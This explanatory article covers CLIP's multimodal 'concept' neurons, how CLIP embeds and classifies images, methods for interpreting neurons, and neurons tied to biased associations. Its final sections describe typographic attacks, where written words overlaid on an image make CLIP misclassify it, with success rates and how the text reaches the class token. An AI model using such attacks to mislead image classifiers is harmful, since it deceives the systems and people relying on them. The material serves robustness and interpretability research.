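# Concept neurons in CLIP and how they shape its image embedding

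## How CLIP turns an image into a vector that can be compared with text

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that place images and text in one shared vector space, called the joint space. OpenAI released the first of them in 2021. In each model, an image encoder turns a picture into a single list of several hundred numbers, the image embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length, the text embedding. The embedding of a dog picture should point in nearly the same direction as the embedding of the words "a photo of a dog". The image encoder contains thousands of neurons, some of which respond to one concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. Researchers want to know how these neurons affect the image embedding, because CLIP classifies an image from that embedding alone.

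In 2026 CLIP-style encoders mostly serve as the image-handling part of larger systems. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL among the language models that take in images through a CLIP encoder. Most multimodal language models still use a pretrained vision encoder, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), and a common choice is SigLIP 2, which was trained in the CLIP style on 40 billion image-text samples. This may change. Some recent models train the encoder from scratch along with the language model, or drop it, and Brown and colleagues found little advantage in pretraining the encoder separately when total compute was equal.

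### Contrastive training

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the public internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and names from English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query to roughly balance the subjects.

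OpenAI first trained a network to produce each image's caption word by word. It learned slowly because the exact words are hard to guess, since the same picture can carry a description, a joke or a product name. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, this network learned three times more slowly than a much simpler one that predicted only which words occur in the caption. OpenAI then switched to the easier task of matching a set of images to their captions, which made learning four times more efficient than with the simpler network.

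A training step works like this. The two encoders process a batch of N pairs, with N = 32,768, and the program scores every image against every caption. Of the N × N scores, N belong to true pairs and the remaining N² − N, about a billion, belong to false ones. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

Here u is the image embedding and v is the text embedding. The numerator is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the denominator divides out their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, perpendicular vectors score 0 and opposite vectors score −1.

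For each image, a softmax function turns its scores with the N captions into probabilities, and the training loss is low when the true caption gets most of the probability. The program does the same for each caption across the N images and averages the two losses. Training then adjusts both encoders so that the image and text vectors become more similar for true pairs and less similar for false ones.

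The training objective lets CLIP use any clue in the picture to identify the caption. A shop sign that reads "bakery" works as well as the bread in the window. Radford and colleagues noticed early in the project that CLIP was learning a primitive ability to read, though nobody had trained it to read.

### Zero-shot classification

A trained CLIP model can sort images into classes it wasn't specifically trained to recognize, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a sentence, and CLIP encodes the sentences. The predicted class is the one whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding.

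Suppose the embeddings had three numbers instead of several hundred, and that a photograph came out as (2, 1, 2), a vector of length 3. The made-up candidates are:

| Text | Text embedding | Length | Dot product with the image | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a dog" | (4, 0, 3) | 5 | 14 | 14/15 = 0.93 |
| "a photo of a cat" | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 11 | 11/15 = 0.73 |
| "a photo of a car" | (−2, 2, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

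The answer is "dog". To get probabilities, the released code multiplies the similarities by 100 and applies a softmax. If the similarity for "dog" is 0.2 higher than for "cat", "cat" gets a probability of about two in a billion.

CLIP can strongly favor one label over another even when their cosine similarities to the image differ only slightly. In one example on the code page for OpenAI's *CLIP*, the model assigns a picture of a diagram 99.3% probability for "a diagram" and 0.4% for "a dog". Working backwards through the softmax, the two cosine similarities differ by only about 0.055. In the other example, "snake" gets 65% and "turtle" 12%, with a difference of about 0.017. A small change to the image embedding can therefore change the label.

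The wording of the sentence also affects accuracy. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet has a class for each. Using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different sentence templates added another 3.5 points. With such templates, the best CLIP model of 2021 classified 76.2% of ImageNet correctly. This matched the original ResNet-50, an older image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs, even though CLIP used none of those labels.

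### Two kinds of image encoder

Radford and colleagues trained five image encoders as ResNets and three as vision transformers. The architecture affects how far researchers can trace a neuron's influence.

A ResNet is a convolutional network. It slides small filters across the image, layer after layer, and each layer produces a coarse grid with one number per channel at every location. The layers are grouped into blocks, and each block adds its input to its output. An ordinary ResNet ends by averaging over the last grid, but CLIP's version ends with attention pooling, which *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) describes. Each location in the last grid becomes a token, which is a vector of the channel values there. The mean of these tokens becomes an extra token, called the class token. The network adds a learned position vector to every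 token and runs one attention layer, and the output at the class token is the image embedding. In the model RN50x4, which takes images 288 pixels square, the last block has 2,560 channels and the embedding has 640 numbers.

A vision transformer starts by cutting the image into square patches. The model ViT-B/32 cuts a 224-pixel image into 49 patches, each 32 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a token of 768 numbers. It adds a class token here as well, but this one is a learned vector that starts out identical for every image, so whatever it ends up holding about the picture has to come from the other tokens. Twelve layers follow. Each consists of an attention step and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step, and each step adds its output to what is already there:

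$$\hat{Z}^{l} = Z^{l-1} + \text{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1}), \qquad Z^{l} = \hat{Z}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})$$

$Z^l$ holds all the tokens after layer l, and MSA stands for multi-head self-attention. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a fixed projection matrix P maps the class token's state from 768 numbers to the 512 numbers of the image embedding.

An attention step consists of several attention heads working side by side, 12 per layer in ViT-B/32. A head copies a weighted mix of information from other tokens, passed through a fixed matrix. For the class token, the output of head h is

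$$\sum_{i} a_i^{h}(I)\, W_{VO}^{h}\, z_i$$

where $z_i$ is token i, $W_{VO}^{h}$ is the head's own matrix, the same for every image, and $a_i^{h}(I)$ is the attention weight on token i. The head computes those weights afresh for each image by comparing the class token with every token, and they sum to one. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. The MLP handles each token on its own.

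Each attention and MLP step in a vision transformer adds its output to the class token's vector, so the token's final state is its starting vector plus all of those outputs. Multiplying this sum by the projection matrix P gives the same result as multiplying each term by P and then adding. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) uses this to write the image embedding as a sum with one term per step.

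The same decomposition fails for most of a ResNet because each block's addition is followed by a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Applying a ReLU to a sum can give a different result from applying it to each term and then adding. For example, 3 and −2 add up to 1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, but applying the ReLU to each number first gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Bu and Gandelsman therefore decompose the embedding only from the output of the last block onward.

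The formulas here omit layer normalisation, which vision transformers use to rescale each token before the attention steps and again before P. The published experiments on vision transformers use correction terms to account for it.

### What a neuron is, and what it writes

A neuron is one channel of a layer, measured after the layer's non-linearity. It has a separate activation at every location in the image. A high activation reflects the network's estimate that the neuron's pattern is strongly present at that location.

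In a vision transformer the neurons are in the MLP steps. The MLP multiplies a token by an input matrix to get N numbers, passes each through a GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU), and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Each of the N numbers is one neuron. Its activation on token i, in the notation of Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, is $p_i^{l,n}(I)$, for neuron n of layer l. The matching column of the output matrix, $w^{l,n}$, is the neuron's output weight vector. What the neuron writes to the residual stream at token i is the product of the two:

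$$e_i^{l,n} = p_i^{l,n}(I)\; w^{l,n}$$

If the neuron has an activation of 3 and an output weight vector of (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), it adds (0.6, −0.3, 1.2) to that token. The activation varies across images and patches, but the output weight vector is fixed, so what the neuron adds is always a multiple of that vector.

A neuron adds its output to the representation of the token where it fired. When that token is a patch token, the output affects the image embedding only if a later attention head passes its effect to the class token.

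In CLIP's ResNets, the neurons that matter for tracing are the channels of the last block after its ReLU, with one activation per grid location. These neurons have no residual stream left to write to, so their output vectors come from the attention pooling layer. Each head of that layer has a matrix that maps the C channels directly into the joint space, and each row of the matrix is one neuron's output vector for that head. A ResNet neuron therefore has one output vector per head.

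### Labelling directions with text, and mean-ablation

Because CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, we can use text to label the vector that a component adds to the image embedding, which most image networks do not allow. The dot product of that vector with a text embedding is the amount by which the component raises or lowers the image's score for that text, before the score is divided by the image embedding's length. That division is the same for every class, so it doesn't change which class scores highest. If the vector has a high dot product with "dog" and a low one with everything else, "dog" is a fair label for it.

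Suppose one component supplied (1, 0, 0.5) of the earlier photograph's embedding, (2, 1, 2). With the text embeddings scaled to length one, that component contributes 1.1 to the score for "dog", 0.4 to "cat" and −0.5 to "car". The full scores are 2.8 for "dog" and 2.2 for "cat". Without the component they would be 1.7 and 1.8, and the photograph would be classified as a cat.

The label describes the component's effect on the output, which may differ from what activates the component, and its quality is limited by the list of candidate texts. It also applies only to vectors in the joint space. The output weight vector of a vision transformer neuron is in the residual stream, so it must be mapped through P, or through a later head's matrix and then P, before it can be compared with text.

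Researchers test a component's importance with mean-ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a set of images, and they measure how much the results worsen. Deleting the component is a cruder test because it also removes any constant amount the component adds to every image, which the rest of the network may rely on. If the component above averages (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) over the set, mean-ablation turns the embedding into (1.1, 1.2, 1.6), and the label changes from dog to cat.

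Researchers usually measure the effect by comparing zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet before and after replacing a component's contribution with its average. In their study of second-order effects, Gandelsman and colleagues computed the averages over about 5,000 training images and replaced all the neuron contributions of a layer at once. Replacing a component that adds the same vector to every image doesn't reduce accuracy, however long the vector is, because the component doesn't help distinguish one image from another.

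## Neurons that respond to a concept in photographs, drawings and written words

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) published the first close study of CLIP's neurons, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They looked at the last convolutional layer of four CLIP ResNets, which feeds attention pooling, and found neurons that respond to one subject in photographs, drawings and pictures of written words. They called these multimodal neurons, after similar cells in the human brain. The study dealt mainly with what activates the neurons, and less with what they add to the image embedding.

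### The Halle Berry cell and the Spider-Man neuron

The brain cells came from a study of eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had placed electrodes deep in the brain to find where the seizures started. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used these electrodes to record from the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in forming memories. In the first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. If a unit (one cell, or a few that the electrode could not separate) responded to a picture, the researchers showed the patient three to eight different pictures of the same subject in a later session.

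One unit fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her dressed as Catwoman, and for a drawing of her. It also fired for the words "Halle Berry" alone, but not for other people dressed as Catwoman. A face and a written name look nothing alike, so the unit must have been responding to something more abstract than appearance. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and only 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same subject. Eight of the 132 responded both to a subject and to its written name.

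CLIP's best-known concept neuron is neuron 244 in the model RN50x4. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh came across it while looking through the images that activated it most. It responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, real spiders, spider-shaped icons, and a picture of the word "spider". It also responds to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics. Goh and colleagues contrast it with a person-detecting neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier. That neuron responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

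The image encoder receives only pixels, so the words in these tests are always shown as images. A neuron that responds to the word "spider" must therefore be responding to how the written word looks.

Goh and colleagues suggest why these neurons form. Language models tend to learn topic features, which are active for a whole field of related words. Because the text encoder's output must match the image encoder's, either the text encoder loses any topic features it has or the image encoder learns visual versions of them. Matching images to captions also depends on cultural knowledge. To match a photograph of a politician to its caption, a model needs to recognize the politician, and some knowledge of what the politician talks about helps.

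The researchers found multimodal neurons in every size of CLIP they examined. An earlier version, which OpenAI had trained to write captions word by word, seemed to have much the same features. This informal comparison suggests that pairing images with captions matters more than the contrastive loss.

### How to find out what a neuron responds to

The simplest way to study what a neuron responds to is to run a large set of images through the network and keep the ones that activate it most. Researchers found the Spider-Man neuron this way. The results are real pictures and easy to interpret, but each picture contains many things. If a neuron's top images all show a costumed hero on a city rooftop, the neuron might be responding to the rooftop. These images also show only the neuron's strongest activations, and it may behave differently at its usual levels.

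Feature visualisation avoids the first problem by making an image from scratch. A program repeatedly adjusts the image's pixels to raise the neuron's activation, so what appears in the image is there because it activates the neuron, not because it accompanies something else in photographs. The method works badly for a neuron that responds to several kinds of image, because the program either draws them on top of each other or draws only one. Goh and colleagues also had trouble getting it to work on the largest CLIP model, for reasons they could not identify.

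They therefore developed faceted feature visualisation, which steers the image towards a theme such as faces, text, logos or architecture. First they collect pictures of the theme and train a linear classifier to tell them from ordinary pictures, using the activations of an earlier layer. Then the program looks for the image x that maximises

$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

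Here g(x) is the list of activations in the earlier layer, f computes the neuron's activation from that list, and w holds the classifier's weights. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The gradient ∇f is how fast the neuron's activation rises with each earlier activation, so g(x) ⊙ ∇f estimates how much each earlier feature contributes to the neuron. The second term is large when the contributing features are typical of the theme.

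A simpler second term, $w^{T}g(x)$, would reward any feature typical of the theme, whether or not it affects the neuron. Suppose a made-up neuron computes f = 2a + 3b, where a detects red masks and b detects the letters "spider". A third feature, c, detects noses and has no effect on the neuron. The face classifier's weights on a, b and c are 1, −1 and 1. The simpler term is then 10 for an image that is mostly nose, with (a, b, c) = (1, 0, 9), and 3 for an image that is all mask, with (3, 0, 0), even though the neuron's activation is 2 for the first and 6 for the second.

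| Image | Neuron's activation | Total with the simpler term | Total with the faceted term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly nose (1, 0, 9) | 2 | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| All mask (3, 0, 0) | 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

The simpler objective scores the nose higher than the mask, while the faceted one does the reverse. Goh and colleagues found that their faceted objective produced much better images in practice. But because the researcher picks the theme, a face in the result shows only that some face can activate the neuron, not how often faces do so in ordinary pictures.

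To test whether a neuron responds to written words, the researchers made images containing only English words and ranked the words by how strongly they activated the neuron. Some word will rank highest even if the neuron barely responds to text, and some neurons respond to spelling rather than meaning. One fires for words ending in "-ing", and fires more weakly the more letters would have to change to produce that ending. A ranking is therefore good evidence of a concept only if several of the top words have related meanings and different spellings.

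In the most careful method, the researchers divided the neuron's whole range of activations into equal steps and took a fixed number of images from each. They had to check millions of images to fill the extreme steps. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. From these labels, the researchers estimated what fraction of the images at each activation level belonged to each category. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images this way and plotted the results. The test was only partly blind, because the labeller had a hypothesis about the neuron when choosing the categories.

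The plots measure precision (the share of strongly activating images that show the concept), not recall (the share of images of the concept that activate the neuron). Suppose a collection of ten million images includes 1,000 of a politician, and a neuron fires strongly for 100 of those and nothing else. Its activation is near zero for the other 900, as it is for the almost ten million unrelated images. Someone who labels 50 images from each step will find the politician in every strongly activating image and almost certainly in none of the rest. The plot will look perfect, though the neuron misses 90% of the images of the politician.

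### How many neurons have a clear meaning

Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and sorted them by hand. They judged 38 (76%) interpretable. Another 9 (18%) were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated concepts, though the researchers could make sense of each one. They could not yet explain the remaining 3 (6%).

The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is 64% to 88%, which accounts for chance in which 50 neurons were picked but not for mistakes in judging them. People are good at finding a theme in a handful of pictures, and the researchers did not report a matching count for random combinations of neurons, which would show how often a theme appears by chance. They say only that single neurons seemed easier to interpret than random combinations. The audit supports the claim that most neurons in this layer look meaningful to a person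 who studies them, but the exact share is uncertain.

The researchers grouped the neurons into families, including people, regions, emotions, religions, holidays, brands, art styles, fictional universes, colours and periods of time. Many of them respond to pictures and words that have only their meaning in common:

| Neuron | Pictures | Written words |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Smiles | "joy" |
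| Surprise | Shocked faces, even when mostly covered | "OMG!", "WTF" |
| Yellow | Yellow things | "yellow", "banana", "lemon" |
| Jesus Christ | Crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him | His name |
| Mental illness | Sad or stressed faces and drugs, all weakly | "depression", "therapy", "psycho" |

OpenAI had filtered the training captions to be in English, yet some neurons respond to words in other languages. A "positivity" neuron responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and to the Indonesian "Selamat". The researchers found no neurons that respond to the meaning of words in a non-Latin script. Arabic or Chinese writing activates the neuron for the matching region, apparently regardless of what the words mean.

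### The Trump neuron

Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model. OpenAI collected the training data in 2019, and the researchers guess that data from 2016 would also have produced a neuron for Hillary Clinton.

One neuron in CLIP responds to Donald Trump. About 650 images from across its activation range were labelled, and more than 90% of those that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero had to do with Trump, including photographs, caricatures and effigies of him. The neuron also responds to his slogans and political symbols, and more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

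A second experiment chose images by who was in them instead of by how strongly they activated the neuron, which makes up for some of what the labelling method misses. The researchers searched Google Images for pictures of eleven well-known people and measured how strongly each person's pictures activated the neuron. Every picture showed the person giving a speech at a microphone, so the setting can't explain the differences. In general, the more closely one would associate a person with Trump, the more strongly their pictures activated the neuron.

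Some images, including pictures of Martin Luther King Jr. and of rainbow flags, gave the neuron a negative activation. Only four images in the labelled set showed Black or gay rights themes, so the researchers tested ten more for each theme, chosen without looking at their activations. These reliably produced activations of about −3 to −6 standard deviations. The researchers measured these values before the ReLU. The negative values help show what the neuron has learned, but the ReLU sets them to zero, so they don't affect the image embedding.

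### Region neurons

Region neurons respond to many signs of a place, such as its city names, architecture, clothing, wildlife and the faces of its most common ethnic group. Many also respond to the matching part of an unlabeled world map. The regions range in size from the whole Northern Hemisphere to the west coast of the United States.

Goh and colleagues counted the neurons that respond to places by looking at the five written words that activated each neuron most. For 64 of the 2,560 neurons in RN50x4 (2.5%), all five were geographic, such as the names of countries, cities or currencies. This strict count leaves out a Canada neuron with "hockey" among its top words and a German one with "volkswagen". The researchers estimated the share at about 4% with such cases included. It rises to as much as 8% with neurons that mainly represent something else but also respond to a place, such as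 an entrepreneurship neuron that responds to California on a map.

RN50x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa. The researchers studied one of them closely and labelled more than 400 images. They call it the East Africa neuron, but the label is only approximate, because the word that activates it most is "Ghana", a West African country. The images that activate it most strongly show flags, country names, maps, and the logos of local phone companies and television networks. Images that activate it moderately mostly show people of African descent.

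This matters because medium activations are much more common than high ones. In everyday pictures the neuron mostly tracks ethnicity, though someone who looked only at the top images would call it a neuron for the national symbols of African countries. Goh and colleagues suggest the difference arises because a person's appearance is weak evidence of a region but is present in every picture of people, while a flag is strong but rare evidence. They had not seen such a sharp change between medium and strong activation in the other neurons they studied closely. Three or so detailed case studies are too few to tell how common it is.

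### Biased associations

Some neurons link a group of people with something harmful or insulting. OpenAI listed three in RN50x4 when it announced the research. Neuron 1895 responds to the Middle East and is associated with terrorism, neuron 395 responds to both immigration and Latin America, and neuron 1257 responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI compared the last association to earlier photo-tagging incidents in other systems and called it unacceptable.

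Goh and colleagues also tested whether the association between Muslims and terrorism extended beyond a few selected neurons. They ran pictures of words through the encoder and subtracted the average result for 10,000 English words from each vector, to remove what all pictures of black text on white have in common. The vector for "Terrorist" then had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with the vector for "Muslims", the highest score for any word that doesn't contain "terror". The association is therefore part of the image encoder's wider representation, and removing one neuron would probably not get rid of it.

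These tests don't measure how often CLIP gives a biased answer. Other neurons can separate two groups that one neuron lumps together, and a neuron for a sensitive topic may be useful. Goh and colleagues give the example of a "toxic" neuron that responds to hate speech. Such a neuron might help CLIP match a hateful image to a caption that argues against it. They treat neurons for sensitive topics as warning signs of where to look for bias. OpenAI expected the associations to persist in systems built on CLIP, whether or not developers trained the model further.

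### Concepts without a neuron

CLIP can recognize many things for which nobody has found a neuron. OpenAI's researchers found that it could often tell when one of their own photographs was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood. They searched hard for a San Francisco neuron but did not find one, and they could not explain the ability as a simple sum of neurons for ideas like "California" and "city". They suspected that the information is encoded in a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated pattern.

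CLIP represents most of the people it recognizes with a combination of neurons, often ones for related people or subjects. The Trump neuron, for example, helps to represent Mike Pence. Models also differ in which concepts have their own neuron. Every model that Goh and colleagues examined has an Australia neuron, but some have no neuron for the United Kingdom and seem to cover it with one for Europe. A missing neuron is therefore poor evidence that CLIP lacks the concept, and a catalogue of neurons is an incomplete list of what the model can recognize.

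### Concept cell, grandmother cell or topic feature

Neuroscientists have two names for a brain cell like the one that responds to Halle Berry. In the 1960s Jerome Lettvin imagined a "grandmother cell", which would respond to one familiar person and nobody else. The other name, "concept cell", implies less. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* uses it for a cell that responds to exactly one of the pictures shown and also to the written name of what is in that picture. Of the 314 cells in that study that responded to a single picture, 86 also responded to the name.

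Like a concept cell, the Spider-Man neuron responds to both pictures and words. It is not a grandmother cell, which would respond to only one thing, because it also responds to spiders and to other characters. The human cells may not be grandmother cells either. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that any cell responded to only one thing, and they gave three reasons. Some of their units responded to two different people. Each patient was shown only a tiny fraction of the things he or she could recognize. Finally, if each cell responded to just one of the many thousands of things a person knows, the researchers would have been very lucky to find the right picture in a set of about 90. They succeeded in about half an hour, which suggests that each cell responds to more things than they observed.

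Later recordings fit this. The "Jennifer Aniston" cell from the same 2005 study also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. CLIP has no Aniston neuron, but its *Friends* neuron fires for her, and this evidence suggests the human cell might also be called a *Friends* neuron. *An extension of the localist representation theory* defends the grandmother-cell view by citing a cell that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name. That cell also responded, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

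The human cells may seem more selective partly because researchers can test them with only a few pictures, while they can run millions of images through a single CLIP neuron. If they had tested the Trump neuron on only 90 assorted photographs, it would probably have seemed to respond only to Trump.

Goh and colleagues avoided the name "concept neuron" because they thought it would lead people to read too much into the comparison. They prefer to think of a multimodal neuron as a visual version of a topic feature, which is active to different degrees for everything related to a subject. This reading best fits the evidence on CLIP because it accounts for the weaker responses to Pence and Bannon and the medium activations of the East Africa neuron. The grandmother-cell reading works only for the Trump neuron's highest activations, which are rare. Weaker positive activations also pass through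 the ReLU to the attention pooling layer, so a description that omits them would miss much of what the neuron can contribute to the image embedding.

*Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) compared CLIP with the brain using whole patterns of activity from brain scans, which cannot pick out single cells. Its result supports a general likeness between models like CLIP and the hippocampus, which contains concept cells, but does not show whether any CLIP neuron works like any one of those cells.

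### What later studies have retested

OpenAI released the weights of RN50x4 and a public catalogue of images for each of its neurons, and later researchers have checked parts of the 2021 work on other models. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) came closest to repeating it in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, which studied the same layer in a smaller CLIP model, ResNet-50. For each of 512 neurons, they collected the 100 most activating images out of a million, kept 36 that resembled one another, and asked the language model GPT-4V what these had in common. They then generated 50 new images of the proposed concept and 50 of close alternatives. They paired every concept image with every alternative image and scored the concept by the share of pairs in which the concept image activated the neuron more.

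Neuron 11, which GPT-4V described as "nfl team merchandise", scored 0.984 against alternatives such as tennis merchandise. This is a harder test than looking at top images, because the new pictures were not used to choose the description. Written words were again prominent. Where an older automatic method had labelled 168 of the 512 neurons simply "text", Hoang and colleagues could often name the particular word or subject. However, they keep only images that resemble one another, which discards evidence that a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Their work supports many individual descriptions but cannot confirm the 76% figure.

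Vision transformers also have concept-like neurons. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) used feature visualisation on the MLP neurons of CLIP transformers. One neuron responds to boomboxes, record players and a performer on stage, which all relate to music but look nothing alike. Another responds to skeletons, zombies and bloody weapons. The researchers did not find such neurons in transformers trained only to classify images. They took their example images from ImageNet and did not test pictures of words, so the study shows that the neurons respond to abstract concepts but not whether they respond to written words.

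Most later work on transformers has moved from neurons to features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned set. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found features in CLIP ViT-B/16 that closely resemble the region neurons. One responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responds to crashes in both photographs and cartoons. They found no comparable features in DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions. This supports the idea that captions produce these concepts.

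Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues did similar work on four CLIP transformers of different sizes in *From What to How* (2025). They found hundreds of features with unexpected meanings, including some that respond to writing in the image. The largest models also had such features, so text-sensitive features are not limited to the 2021 ResNets.

The audit's percentages can't be assumed to hold for these models, though. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared raw neurons with sparse features and found the features consistently easier to interpret. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) built sparseness into the model from the start of training. Its image embedding has 55,296 numbers, of which fewer than 1% are active for a typical image, and the model classified images about as well as an ordinary CLIP model. They call a feature multimodal when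 it is active for both image and text inputs, which is different from responding to a picture of a word. None of these studies repeats the hand audit of 50 neurons, or the blind labelling of a neuron's full range, on a vision transformer or a newer encoder.

In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether newer encoders treat a written symbol and a picture as the same concept, using whole embeddings rather than neurons. They paired images of two raised fingers with similar images of three, took the average change in the embedding as a direction, and compared it with the change from a handwritten 2 to a handwritten 3. In a transformer trained only to classify images, the match was no better than for random pairs. The average cosine similarity was 0.23 in a CLIP model and 0.30 in a SigLIP model. A direction taken from digits scored about 0.65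 on other digits in both models, so most of the change from two to three still depends on the kind of picture. OpenAI had listed three neurons in RN50x4 that seem to count. A direction can run across many neurons, so it remains unknown whether CLIP and SigLIP transformers have counting neurons of their own.

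## Written words that change how CLIP classifies an image

A word written on an object, or laid over a photograph of it, can make CLIP classify the image as whatever the word names. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. In one example, the word "iPod" appears eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Alec Radford had suggested looking for such attacks after the team noticed that CLIP was using text to classify images.

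### How a word can outweigh the object

Goh and colleagues attributed the attacks to multimodal neurons. One neuron responds to piggy banks as well as to dollar signs and the words "price" and "cheap". A neuron's output vectors are fixed, so this one moves the image embedding in the same direction whether a piggy bank or a price tag activated it.

Suppose a dog neuron and a piggy-bank neuron each add 1 to the score of their own class for every unit of activation. A photograph of a dog activates the dog neuron at 3 and the piggy-bank neuron at 0, so "dog" wins by 3 to 0. Someone then adds dollar signs without hiding the dog. The dog neuron stays at 3, but the dollar signs activate the piggy-bank neuron at 5, so "piggy bank" wins by 5 to 3.

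Objects can also be more ambiguous than words, because a small dog could belong to any of several breeds, while a written word names a single class. For a photograph of a Chihuahua, the model gave "Chihuahua" only 17.5% and "Miniature Pinscher" 14.3%, and most of its other leading guesses were also dogs. When "pizza" was written over the picture eight times, the model gave "pizza" 83.7%.

### The 2021 test

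The team first put handwritten labels on household objects, which often changed how the model classified them. To measure how often such attacks work, they wrote a program that laid text over 1,000 ImageNet validation images, always in the same font and at the same eight positions. An attack counted as a success if the target class became the most likely one and the model had not already assigned the image to that class. Without the text, the model (RN50x4) classified 74.2% of images correctly.

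| Target class | Text added | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues reported that their best attacks succeeded 97% of the time and changed about 7% of the pixels. Adversarial patches, which are stickers that an optimisation program designs to fool a classifier, had achieved similar results on a different model. A typographic attack can be made with only a pen and without access to the model.

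The researchers found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for neurons that respond to particular text. They found "shark" by trying out short ImageNet class names. The success rates come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features with ImageNet's labels. The probe never uses the class names as text, so the word "trash" can cause a misclassification only by producing features that the probe has learned to associate with photographs of waste containers.

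This is good evidence that words and objects share features in CLIP, but weaker evidence that single neurons are responsible. Two separate neurons, one for the written word and one for the object, could move the image embedding in the same direction and leave CLIP just as vulnerable. Removing the piggy-bank neuron and repeating the attack would test this directly, but the researchers did not report doing so.

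In the Stroop effect, people are slower and make more mistakes when they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "green" in red ink. CLIP also made a great many errors when it classified pictures of such words by colour. It can't take longer over a hard case, as people can, because it does the same amount of computation for every image.

### How words reach the class token in vision transformers

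Misleading text also affects vision transformers. In a July 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues tested five models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 images with misleading labels. The models gave the written word as their answer for 31% to 46% of the images. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The smallest model had the lowest rate, followed by the largest.

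Only attention moves information between tokens, so information about a word in the corner of a picture has to reach the class token through attention heads, even if neurons recognised the word first. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers and heads where this happens.

Researchers added a wrong class name to each image in ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer. One probe predicted the object and the other the written word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half, and passed 99% at the last layer of every model tested.

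Attention steps consistently raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLP steps tended to lower it. Hufe and colleagues also counted how many independent directions account for 95% of the variation in the class token. In the smallest model, this number mostly fell after MLP steps, especially in layers 3 to 7, but it rose after those in layers 9 and 11. Hufe and colleagues suggest that the MLP steps compress or discard information.

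These probes show when the word reaches the class token, but not where the network recognises it. Neurons at the patch tokens may turn the letter shapes into a representation of the word, which an attention head then copies to the class token. The neurons that lower the probes' accuracy act on the class token, so their effect is not evidence about the neurons at the patch tokens.

### Silencing the heads that carry words

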